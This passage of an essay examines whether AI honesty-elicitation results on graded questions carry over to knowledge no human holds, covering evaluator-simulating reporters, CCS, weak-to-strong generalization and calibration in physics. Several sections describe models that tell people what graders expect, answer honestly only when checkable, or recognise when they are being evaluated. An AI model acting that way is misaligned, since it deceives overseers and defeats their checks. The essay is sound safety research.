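Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the system's best guess about the evaluator's opinion differs from its best guess about the truth. A system is robustly capable if it earns as much reward as it can expect to under each set of conditions. When evaluators make learnable mistakes, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator, because an honest system would lose reward on the questions where it could predict the mistake. Random slips need not have this effect,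 because the system cannot predict them.

Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares two goals: giving the best guess about the truth and agreeing with the evaluator. During training, the same policies are best for both. A system that pursues agreement everywhere therefore does as well in training as one that pursues truth, and if the training method favors neither, it may produce the system that pursues agreement. Outside training, whenever the evaluator is wrong, that system gives the same wrong answer.

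In an ordinary experiment, the labelers are the evaluator, and graded questions that they get wrong would expose a system that simulates them. The theorem becomes relevant to graded tests when the experimenter uses the scores to choose which systems or training methods to keep. The experimenter then acts as the evaluator and would be fooled on the questions that only the model can answer. Adding graded questions makes the evaluator right under more conditions, but the theorem still applies as long as the evaluator is wrong under some.

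Economists have ways of paying people to reveal what they believe, but Friedl and colleagues explain why these don't solve the problem. A proper scoring rule, for example, pays forecasters according to how their stated probabilities compare with what happened, so they expect to earn most by being honest. But applying the rule requires knowing the outcome, which serves as an answer key. The rule also rewards honesty each time someone asks, whereas the aim is a system that stays honest when no reward depends on its answer.

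### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

The most important assumption is indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The proof mainly shows that the evaluation simulator is robustly capable. If the training method is indifferent between all robustly capable systems, it follows easily that training may produce the evaluation simulator. A researcher with good reason to think training favors direct translators could accept the proof and still reject the assumption.

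The theorem also covers only feedback on what the system does. Friedl and colleagues suggest methods that reward or penalize what happens inside the system as future work. They assume that the system and the developers describe the world with the same variables and that each question refers clearly to one of those variables, which sets aside the problem of mismatched ontologies. Without these assumptions, honest reporting would be harder to define and probably harder to achieve, so dropping them would not help avoid the theorem's conclusion.

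Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out certainty that a system is honest, but does not estimate how likely honesty is. One training method might produce an honest system in 999 of 1,000 runs and another in only one, and the theorem applies equally to both because neither guarantees honesty. It rests on a more general lemma about training that fits two different goals equally well, whether or not they involve honesty. For instance, an image classifier may have learned to recognize cats or to recognize what its labelers would call a cat, and no set of correctly labeled photographs can show which. People still have good reason to expect the classifier to work on most new photographs of cats.

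Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, and the theorem rules that out, at least among methods that meet its assumptions. It does not answer an experimenter's question about what actual models usually do.

### What behavior reveals about new situations

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give a related result on how much an observer can infer without certainty. They consider an AI system that chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best. An observer sees the system's decisions and their results in one environment and has to predict what it will do in another. They assume that the system is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match what happens in the first environment.

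Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how often each leads to each combination of blood pressure and health. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one particular level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree with every observation so far but make these predictions for the new patients:

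| | Success with treatment 0 | Success with treatment 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal model | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second internal model | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

The system's past behavior does not show which model it has, but it does limit how much higher the system could rate treatment 1's chance of success than the other treatment's. Without any evidence, this difference could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The observations narrow it to between −0.4 and 0.8. Since the difference could still be positive or negative, the observer cannot rule out either choice.

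Observing the system in several environments can narrow the range further. Knowing only that something about the new environment has changed, without knowing how, widens it to the full span from −1 to 1. The frequency of the new condition in the old environment matters as well. In the medical example, the lower limit on the advantage of treatment 1 is

**P(condition and success with treatment 1) + P(condition and failure with treatment 0) − 1**

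where the probabilities come from the old environment and the condition is the blood pressure that the drug produces. As the condition becomes rarer, both probabilities shrink and the limit approaches −1, at which point past behavior reveals nothing.

The same reasoning partly supports the sceptical argument. If the new condition is that no human knows the answer, it never occurs among graded questions, so a bound of this sort would be uninformative. But these bounds allow for every internal model that fits the observations. Bellot and colleagues show that they become tighter when the observer knows something about how the relevant causes are connected. Anyone who thinks graded results transfer needs a similar assumption, such as a reason to expect that a model's way of answering won't change just because no human knows the answer.

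The main bounds also assume that the observer knows what the system is trying to achieve. An expert simulator and a direct translator could share the same model of the world and differ only in what they try to say. Bellot and colleagues briefly relax the assumption by letting the medical system pursue its own notion of health. If that notion agrees with the official measure at least 90% of the time when the measure indicates health, the lower limit for treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the relationship between the two is unknown, it falls to −1. Observers can therefore learn something from behavior even when the system's goal differs slightly from the one they assume, but only if they know roughly how much it differs.

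### Weak points in the premises

The claim that the truth always matches the best-informed human's answer is false if the answer key contains any errors. Suppose experts are wrong about three questions in a hundred and the model has the correct answer to all hundred. The expert simulator scores 100 and the direct translator scores 97, so choosing the higher scorer selects the wrong reporter. This is Theorem 5.1 with experts in place of labelers, and it means the problem is worse than the original argument suggests.

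The claim also needs a date, because a model can answer a question that the best-informed human would get wrong at the time, and a later discovery can then let an experimenter grade the answer.

An expert simulator is also unlikely to score as well as a direct translator on everything, because nobody is the best-informed human on every subject. To answer a list of questions about medicine, shipping and tax law, the reporter would have to imagine the right specialist for each question and work out what that person has read. This is easy when experts have published their opinions and harder when the answer key is a private document. The difficulty may be a reason to assign expert simulators a lower probability before the test. But where such a reporter predicts the specialists correctly, it gets the same score as the direct translator.

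The two reporters can differ on questions that the model gets wrong, not only on those where no human knows the truth. For example, a model might misread some measurements and represent a bridge as sound, but also predict that engineers would call it unsafe. The direct translator would then say the bridge is sound, and the expert simulator would say it is unsafe. A test graded on truth would mark the direct translator's answer wrong, even though it honestly reports what the model believes. An experimenter could use such cases to tell the reporters apart, but would first need evidence of the mistaken belief from the model's internals or its other behavior.

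The final step follows if the earlier ones are true, because two reporters that give identical answers must get identical scores. This applies only to scores, so the reporters could still differ in some other observable way.

### Planted random facts

The strongest objection is that an experimenter can create a fact that no expert could work out. In the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond, the experimenter might flip a coin on each of twenty nights, replace the diamond with a perfect-looking fake if the coin lands heads, and record each flip in a sealed log. The people who label the reporter's training data see only the camera footage, as do any experts they consult. The predictor also receives floor vibration readings, which differ slightly when the fake is on the pedestal.

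The experimenter then asks the reporter, for each night, whether the diamond is real. The footage looks the same either way, and expertise does not help anyone guess a fair coin flip, so a reporter that imitates an expert watching the footage has a 50% chance of being right on each question. Christiano and colleagues' test, in which a trusted operator hides tampering from an observer, is weaker because a more thorough observer could have found the tampering.

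Suppose a direct translator would be right 95% of the time, and the reporter gets all twenty nights right. The result favors the translator over a guesser by

**0.95²⁰ ÷ 0.5²⁰ = 1.9²⁰ ≈ 376,000 to 1**

If the odds before this test were 3 to 2 in favor of the expert simulator, they are now about 250,000 to 1 in favor of the translator. A result of nineteen right and one wrong would still favor the translator by nearly 20,000 to 1. Adding ordinary expert-graded questions could not have changed the odds.

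The flips should not affect anything visible in the footage, because an expert simulator could use it. The vibration readings should be ones that the predictor can interpret but people can't. If an expert could decode them, the reporter might imitate the expert's analysis without drawing on the model's own conclusion.

### A reporter that imitates someone who has read the log

A human simulator would still pass if it simulated a person who had read the log, rather than an expert who had watched the footage, and reported what that person would believe. But the log is not part of its input. To work out what the log contains, it would have to find the model's own representation of whether the diamond is real, attribute that fact to the simulated reader, and then report it. For this question, it would do everything a direct translator does, plus the unnecessary step of simulating a person.

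| Reporter | Question that experts can answer | Coin flip recorded in a log | Truth that no person or record holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler simulator | Labeler's mistaken answer | Guess | What a labeler would believe |
| Expert simulator | Correct answer | Guess | What an expert would believe |
| Simulator of a log reader | Correct answer | Correct answer | What the best-informed person would believe |
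| Direct translator | Correct answer | Correct answer | What the model represents |

The simulator of a log reader therefore reports what the model represents, as a direct translator would, whenever it classifies the answer as something someone could know. Otherwise, it gives the answer a well-informed person would guess.

An experimenter can test where this boundary lies. They might leave the log unread until after the reporter answers, so that nobody knows the flips at the time, and a reporter that answers honestly only when someone has already read the log would fail. They could also keep no log and leave each night's object in a locked box for a jeweler to examine a month later. A reporter that passes this test too must count a fact as knowable if someone will be able to find it out. However far the experimenter continues, no graded test can exclude a reporter that is honest whenever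 anyone could ever grade the answer and imitates people otherwise, because it answers honestly in all of them.

This possibility is much narrower than the original expert simulator, and there are reasons to doubt it. The reporter would need a rule about who could find out what. Because that rule would not change its answers to any question with an answer key, training would not directly favor learning it.

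But a language model may already have learned something like this rule. Predicting a story well requires keeping track of what each character knows, since a character who has not opened a letter can't quote from it. A model that was deliberately hiding something would also have a reason to distinguish questions that people can check from those they cannot. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, writes that models already show signs of getting better at telling when they are being evaluated.

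If such a reporter existed, it would not always be dangerous. A well-informed person asked about a coin flip that nobody could ever check would say they don't know, and a reporter that imitated them would say the same. The danger is greatest where informed people would be confident and wrong, as the clinicians are about the two drugs.

Planted coin flips are also limited because the fact they test, whether the diamond is real, is simple and has a familiar description. A reporter might translate facts of this kind and still imitate people on questions that require long reasoning. Success would show that the reporter can report facts people lack access to, but would be weaker evidence that it can report facts people could not infer.

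The experimenter could make the test harder by planting something that takes more work to find. For example, they could choose at random which of twenty long programs to damage, add a fault too subtle for any reviewer to notice, and ask the reporter which programs are correct. The experimenter would still know the answer because they planted the fault. But a person had to think of the fault, so the test would not include faults that depend on ideas no human has had.

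### What sceptics have said about it

Few people have stated the argument in the strict form given above. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist about AI alignment, came close in comments on a draft of Cotra's 2021 proposal for sandwiching experiments. He thought it could be useful to test whether a system fools people who are easy to fool, while people who are harder to fool check the results. But he added that researchers should not try too many times or use too capable a system, and that the system should not anticipate that better-informed people will check its answers.

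Yudkowsky also questioned whether success would carry over to a more capable system. An experiment might work because the model was too weak to understand human psychology in detail, because it was applying little optimization power, or because the test situations were similar to the training situations. A stronger system might violate all of these conditions. He wanted researchers to state which conditions in their experiments might have been necessary for success.

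The probability of an expert simulator, which the odds example treated as fixed, depends on how well the model can predict experts. A model that cannot predict experts well cannot be a good expert simulator, so a high score from it may be quite strong evidence of direct translation. The same score would be weaker evidence from a later model that could predict experts easily. Experimenters who repeat an old test on a new model should therefore reconsider their starting odds as well as the score.

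Hubinger made a different criticism in his comments on the same draft. He doubted that building models for useful tasks was the best way to learn how to get models to tell people everything they know, because much of the work would be engineering specific to each task. That is a reason to choose experiments carefully, but he did not present it as proof that their results could not transfer.

Hubinger came closer to the argument in November 2025, when he argued that overseeing systems smarter than people is hard because there is no way to obtain the ground truth. When a person can read a record of what a model did and judge it directly, researchers can find a problem and keep working until they fix it. They cannot do this when the problems are too subtle for people to notice. Hubinger thought that researchers had so far met only the easy version of the problem, since they could easily verify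 that the misaligned models they had found were misaligned. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, as saying, similarly, that alignment work was still "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

Yudkowsky discussed the difficulty of alignment again in August 2026, in a debate with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of an organization called Resolution. He began by suggesting that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superhuman AI, and Irving signaled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). This opening disagreement is about how hard the whole problem is, and a person on either side could accept or reject the argument about graded results.

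Hubinger himself still sees a use for tests with known answers. He recommends building *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in ways they know how to detect. Researchers can see which methods work on these models, then generalize to cases they cannot evaluate. He suspects that the strongest evidence for the safety of a future training method will have to come from careful tests of this kind.

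## The argument that graded results do transfer

People who expect graded results to transfer can accept that graded questions alone do not separate a direct translator from an expert simulator, because they have other reasons to think a method that works on graded gaps will work on knowledge no human holds. Some methods don't use human judgments, so whether any human knows the answer may not affect how well they work. Training may also only need to point a model toward a concept it already has. And the gap between humans and a model that surpasses all of them may be much like the gap between novices and today's models.

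### Methods that use no human labels

Training on human labels can produce a human simulator because it rewards agreement with people. Training without labels has no such reward, and in 2022 Collin Burns, then at UC Berkeley, used this difference to argue that graded results transfer. An unsupervised method follows the same procedure on a question a child could answer as on one that no human can. If it works on the questions people can grade, that may be meaningful evidence that it will work on the others. Human feedback, by contrast, gets worse where people stop knowing the answers.

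Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried the idea with a method called *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS. Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researcher writes it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and records the model's internal activations for each version. One version is true and the other false, but they also differ in their last word. To remove that difference, the researcher subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions. A linear probe then turns each version's activations into a probability that it is true. Training adjusts the probe to reduce this loss, averaged over many questions:

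**[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²**

The first term measures consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second measures confidence. Without it, the probe could reach a loss of zero by giving every statement a probability of 0.5. For the two statements about cats, the loss works out as follows:

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
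|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Nobody had to know anything about cats to calculate these numbers. A researcher could calculate the same numbers for whether two common drugs damage the kidneys when taken together, even if no clinician suspected it.

The last two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. CCS can therefore find a feature that separates true statements from false ones without showing which side is true. The researchers tried both assignments and kept the one with the higher accuracy on the test questions. That step requires an answer key and guarantees a score of at least 50%. They also describe a way to choose without labels, but did not use it for their reported results.

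Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%.

In a smaller experiment that is more relevant to honesty, the researchers began each prompt with several wrongly answered questions to encourage more wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model did not fall (82.1% before and 83.8% after), so CCS was not just detecting the answer the model was about to give.

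### Whether a larger model would represent the answer

A probe can only recover an answer that the model represents in a form the probe can read. Burns predicted that much more capable models would represent the correct answers even to questions no human can answer. One reason Burns gave was that this would help a model continue a list of correct answers. Language models also represent whether a review is positive because this helps them predict the rest of it, and Burns argued that representing whether a writer is telling the truth should help in the same way.

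If a model did not do this by default, Burns expected that modest changes would be enough, such as a prompt suggesting that the writer is truthful and knows more than any human. Getting a model to consider whether a statement is true seemed easier to Burns than getting it to say so. Burns gave the whole prediction a probability of about 75–80%, and much of that depended on the possibility of making such changes.

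Burns said that the paper's results provide no evidence for or against this prediction. They do not show that a model represents the truth when humans don't know it, that CCS can recover superhuman knowledge, or that anyone could distinguish what a model believes from what it predicts a human would say. Researchers lacked good ways to test any of these claims.

The main objection is that the difference between human and superhuman questions may affect the model even if it doesn't affect the method. A feature that represents informed human opinion can also have a low CCS loss, so the same procedure could succeed on questions people can answer and fail on the rest.

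It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from avoiding labels. If a model represents truth as a single direction in its activations, answering honestly is simpler than nearly any way of cheating, and a probe trained on human labels would probably find that direction too. If the representation is complicated, CCS may also miss it. On this view, how simply the model represents truth matters more than whether the probe uses labels. Unsupervised methods would still be useful for checking results, because a probe trained without labels cannot have succeeded by overfitting to them.

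Researchers later became less enthusiastic about CCS. They credited it with showing that unsupervised elicitation was worth attempting, but found that other ways of clustering the same pairs of statements did about as well. This suggests that most of the accuracy came from the pairs and little from the loss. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) also reviews proofs and experiments in which CCS finds features other than truth. These are problems with CCS, and Burns's argument would apply equally to a better method, provided the model represents the answer.

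### Labels that only point to a concept

An unsupervised method also needs the right concept to be salient, meaning that training readily picks it out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows this with a task designed to be impossible. The researchers imagined someone who prefers any poem containing the word "sun", then had a model judge which of two poems was better without telling it about the preference. The unsupervised method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favors poems with that word.

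A few labels can be enough to show a model what people want, even if some are wrong. This is the intuition behind *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had small models supervise larger ones. A model that can write complicated code should already have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, people don't have to teach it the difference between good and bad code. The labels only need to be accurate enough to show that this is the difference people care about. The argument also requires the correct concept to be more salient to the model than the labelers' mistakes, since both fit the labels to some extent.

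The researchers fine-tune the small model on correct labels, then fine-tune the large one, the student, on the small model's labels. They also fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, and its performance sets the student's ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* is the fraction of the gap between the small model's performance and this ceiling that the student closes. Anthropic's research agents later worked to raise this score.

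If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 60% of the gap.

The original 2023 experiments used models related to GPT-4 whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Student models beat their supervisors in almost every case, but how much of the performance gap they recovered depended heavily on the task.

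| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% with the largest students | Recovery rises | Rewarding the student's confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% across small gaps | Recovery falls | Training through models of intermediate size |
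| Preferences between chatbot replies | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Little change | Extra training on the conversations, without the preferences |

The largest improvement came from rewarding the student for trusting itself. Burns and colleagues replaced part of the usual training target with the student's own predictions, rounded to a firm yes or no:

**(1 − α) × loss against the supervisor's labels + α × loss against the student's own predictions**

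They raised α to as much as 0.75 for the largest students. On the language datasets, this increased the recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. No method helped on every task. However, Anthropic's agents later succeeded on a task similar to predicting chatbot preferences, which shows that the earlier poor results there were not a fixed limit.

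The most direct evidence for salience came from probes. A linear probe trained on correct labels was right 72% of the time on the original large model, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. The probe's accuracy rose to 78% when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the weak supervisor's labels. The flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, as one would expect if they made a concept the model already had more salient.

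A further experiment shows that recovery depends heavily on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to copy. The researchers added the weak supervisor's guess to every question, so the student could easily imitate it. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and with the confidence reward it fell from about 80% to 4.6%. The correct concept was presumably as familiar to the model as before, but there was now a simpler way to match the labels. Future models trained on human labels may be in a similar position.

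Even without the added sentence, more training can make the student worse. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student often improved at first and then declined as it learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best point added about 15 percentage points to the recovered share on the language datasets, but finding that point required the correct answers.

### A student that had never seen a class label

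Pretraining leakage, in which the student has already read similar questions with answers, is a less encouraging possible explanation for these results. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment that used AlexNet to supervise newer vision models. AlexNet identified 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. The students were two networks trained with DINO, a method that learns to represent images without labels, so they had never seen a class label for this task or any other.

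The researchers left the DINO networks unchanged and trained a linear classifier on top of each one, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs. They then graded the classifiers on another 10,000.

| Student network | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The networks must already have been sorting images in a way that roughly matched the categories, so even labels that were wrong more than 40% of the time were enough to pick those categories out. This is good evidence that elicitation does not depend on the student having seen the answers. The stronger student improved on AlexNet by more points (7.6 compared with 4.1) but recovered a smaller share of its ability. Two students are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern continued, weak supervision would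 leave more of a model's ability unused as the model improved.

The experiment removes only one difference between graded gaps and knowledge no human holds. The photographs show things people recognize and can name, so the concepts were human ones even though the students had never been given the names. Imitation was also harder for these students than it would be for a language model with human labelers.

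### When a student beats its supervisor

Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to explain the effect, which bears on whether it would continue past the limits of human knowledge. Several papers trace it to pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a mathematical model in which the truth is a direction in a high-dimensional space and the student's parameters are another. A student that starts in a random direction learns nothing useful, even from correct labels. If pretraining has left it close enough to the truth, training on weak labels pulls it closer. The strength of the pull satisfies

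**pull toward the truth ≥ μd² − φd**

where *d* is the student's distance from the truth, μ depends on the task, and φ limits how far the supervisor's errors can distort the training signal. The right-hand side is positive as long as *d* is greater than φ/μ. The student therefore improves at first and then stalls at a distance that depends on the supervisor's bias.

Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of intermediate versions of two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points in pretraining. Early versions failed to beat their supervisors. The ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later in pretraining, and it was greater in versions that represented concepts as linear directions. This fits the salience argument well, but it doesn't rule out leakage, because later versions had also been trained on more text that might contain the answers.

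*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly describes the student as learning a difficult, widely useful skill in pretraining and a more specialized one from the supervisor.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) recounts another proposed explanation, that the effect depends on *overlap density*, which is how often training examples contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. Suppose doctors can recognize a kidney disease by swelling, while a model can also detect a subtle pattern in blood tests. When a patient has both signs, the doctors' label is correct, and the model can learn that the blood pattern goes with the disease. It can then diagnose patients who have only the blood pattern, whom the doctors would miss.

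Transfer therefore requires that people correctly judge some of the cases containing the pattern that only the model recognizes. This seems plausible for many unanswered questions, because new knowledge often explains things people had already noticed. But if clinicians call two drugs safe in every case, including every case in which the drugs do harm, the model has no correctly labeled cases of harm to learn from.

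Other papers look at how much the student departs from its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) builds on this inequality:

**student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (disagreement − ε)**

If the supervisor's error is 0.30, its disagreement with the student is 0.12 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. The inequality is appealing because researchers can measure disagreement without knowing the correct answers. But a student can also disagree with its supervisor by making new mistakes, in which case ε is large and the inequality does not guarantee any improvement. Disagreement is therefore a good sign only if there is independent reason to think ε is small.

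A student may also beat its supervisor without revealing any hidden knowledge. If supervisor and student know different things, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* suggests, part of the gain may come from the student learning from its supervisor. Yao and colleagues note that in some mathematical settings, regularization or the network's architecture lets the student beat its supervisor without any pretraining. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a student with exactly its supervisor's capacity and training rule, and examines the role of the number of examples the supervisor labels. So a high score is weaker evidence of elicitation than it first appears, and the case for transfer is stronger where experimenters can show that the student already had the knowledge.

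### Superhuman compared with whom

The word "superhuman" implies a comparison with particular people. A medical model that knows more than patients but less than clinicians is already superhuman relative to a panel of patients. Burns and colleagues accordingly treat supervising superhuman models as a special case of a weak supervisor overseeing a stronger model. If the difficulty depends mainly on the gap between supervisor and model, experimenters can measure how well a method works at gaps of many sizes, then extend the trend to models that surpass the best human.

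Supporters could also try to close a large gap in ability through a series of smaller ones, with each model supervising the next. As an invented example, suppose the first supervisor scores 50% and each new generation of models could score 10 points higher than the last if trained well, giving ceilings of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If weak supervision recovers only 30% of a large gap, using the first supervisor to train the last model directly brings that model to 62%. If it recovers 70% of each smaller gap, the chain produces scores of 57%, 66%, 76% and 86%, and no model falls more than 4.3 points short of its ceiling, however long the chain. A method that works across modest gaps might therefore be enough.

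The evidence for this is mixed. Burns and colleagues found that passing labels through two models of intermediate size helped considerably on chess, especially for the largest students, but only a little in early tests on language datasets and not at all on chatbot preferences. They also fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers and tested them on harder ones. The fine-tuning often improved results on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest puzzles it did not help and sometimes made results slightly worse.

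A more basic problem is that the relation between judge and model changes when the model passes the best human. When patients supervise a language model on medical questions, the training data already includes text by clinicians, who are better judges, and the patients' labels may do little more than direct the model to answer as clinicians do. But if the labelers are the best-informed people, nobody who knows more has written any of the training data. In the chain example, recovery might be 70% at every step until the model passed the best human and then fall to zero, with no sign of this in the earlier steps.

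Supporters can partly answer this by noting that models pass the best humans at different times in different subjects, and that in some of those subjects the answers are on record. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes an example in which the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Pretrained models are far better at this than people, and the unsupervised method brought out more of their ability than prompting with human labels did. A model could learn the pattern from ordinary posts by people who mention their gender, so the training text need not have included anything by an expert at the task.

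This weakens the objection, because it shows that elicitation can work where no human judge is as good as the model. The DINO students, which learned without labels, weaken it further. But the bloggers knew the answers about themselves, and the question uses a familiar concept. The continuity argument is more convincing for questions like this than for questions people would not know how to ask.

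### How far supporters expect transfer to reach

Few supporters need transfer to continue indefinitely. In 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed aligning the first model capable of automating alignment research, then having it work out how to align its successors. They assumed this model would be only moderately superhuman, with a gap of perhaps four orders of magnitude in effective compute, which is smaller than the range their experiments covered. They also assumed it would have a natural concept of something like honesty, and that this concept would generalize in a way people would endorse if they understood everything the model understood. They did not consider either assumption safe by default.

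Paul Christiano, whose 2021 report posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, now seems to expect a similar limit. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) summarizes Christiano's view in *Paul Christiano*, an interview from November. According to his summary, fixing reward hacks, where a model earns a high score without doing what was wanted, and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution as they improve. This forecast concerns alignment methods in general, but it suggests that success with good graders should carry over for a while and then stop being enough.

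A few generations may not be long. Christiano told Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down.

The limit of transfer is hard to predict. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalize, and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Pachocki concludes that the ability to test alignment techniques is arguably more important than the techniques themselves. Supporters of transfer would then have to keep checking whether it holds as models improve. OpenAI's main way of checking has been to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but its own evaluations indicate that this is becoming less reliable.

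## How other sciences justify inference from known cases to unknown ones

Physicists and biologists often have to trust methods whose answers they cannot check. A new instrument may be the only way to detect what physicists are looking for, and toxicologists want to know whether a substance causes cancer in people without giving it to them. Philosophers of science have studied how researchers justify relying on such methods, and their arguments suggest a standard for judging whether an AI model's results on questions with known answers carry over to questions whose answers no human knows.

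### The experimenter's regress

In 1969, Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves, which Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. His detector was a large aluminum bar in a vacuum. A passing wave should make the bar vibrate slightly, and crystals would turn the vibrations into an electrical signal. Weber reported about seven peaks a day. Other physicists were sceptical, because a universe that produced that much gravitational radiation would soon burn itself up. Six other experiments detected no gravitational waves.

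Harry Collins, a sociologist who interviewed the physicists in the 1970s, doubted that these results could settle the question by themselves. His 1985 book *Changing Order* described a problem he called the *experimenter's regress*. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth. They have to check whether a detector gives the correct result to find out whether it is good, but the correct result depends on whether detectable waves reach the Earth. Feiten recounts in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that Weber found fault with all six of the other experiments, and that his own critics found fault with five of them.

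The regress does not arise when everyone can see whether a device works. Collins also studied a scientist who struggled to build a new kind of laser. Once it worked, nobody disputed that it did, because a working laser could vaporize concrete. Vaporizing concrete was in effect a test with a known answer. A model's reporter is more like Weber's bar when no human can answer the questions, because people would judge it by whether its answers are right, which they don't know.

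### Calibration with an artificial signal

Some of Weber's critics tested their detectors by sending electrostatic pulses into the bars and checking whether the equipment registered them. They eventually persuaded Weber to do the same. This seems to break the circle, because physicists know when they sent each pulse. Graded questions serve the same purpose in tests of AI models.

Collins replied that calibration assumes the artificial signal affects the instrument in nearly the same way as the unknown one. This assumption is too obvious to mention for a voltmeter, since its scale is set with the same sort of voltages it later measures. It was open to dispute for Weber's bar, because an electrostatic pulse pushes on one end of the bar, while a gravitational wave acts on the whole bar. One researcher objected to the pulses for this reason and tried the gravity of a small rotating bar instead.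 Collins pointed out that Weber could have rejected this too, because a rotating mass nearby exerts a changing gravitational pull and does not reproduce the effect of a wave from a distant source.

Weber suggested that real waves came in longer pulses than expected, and that his nonlinear method of analysis detected them better than his critics' linear method. If so, a detector's performance on short artificial pulses was a poor guide to its performance on real waves. Similarly, a reporter's success on questions experts can answer would mean little if the model handled questions differently when no human could answer them.

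Artificial signals are especially important when an instrument finds nothing. Franklin (2004), in *Doing Much About Nothing*, describes them as perhaps the most typical way for physicists to show that they would have seen an effect had it existed. People would need the same assurance when a reporter indicates that a plan has no hidden dangers.

### Franklin's independent grounds

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, argues that calibration is one of several grounds for trusting an instrument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which he later revised with Slobodan Perović, lists others. Physicists can rule out plausible sources of error, repeat a measurement with a different kind of apparatus, or rely on a well-supported theory of how the instrument works. Sometimes the results themselves give a reason to trust the instrument. Galileo's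 primitive telescope might have produced false spots of light, but it was very unlikely to have produced spots that moved like Jupiter's moons and obeyed Kepler's third law.

Several such grounds counted against Weber. His critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. They ran his nonlinear method on their own data and looked specifically for long pulses, but found nothing. Weber's apparatus also failed to detect the calibration pulses. He admitted to a programming error that had created false coincidences between his two detectors, and he reported coincidences between data taken four hours apart. Franklin concludes that physicists made a reasoned judgment, although they had no formal rule for how many errors were too many.

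Independent grounds are valuable because they are unlikely to fail together. Suppose a faulty instrument has a 30% chance of passing each of four checks. If the checks are independent, it has less than a 1% chance of passing all four. If the checks all miss the same faults, the chance stays at 30%. A thousand questions graded by experts are closer to one check repeated a thousand times, since a model that simulates an expert passes all of them for the same reason.

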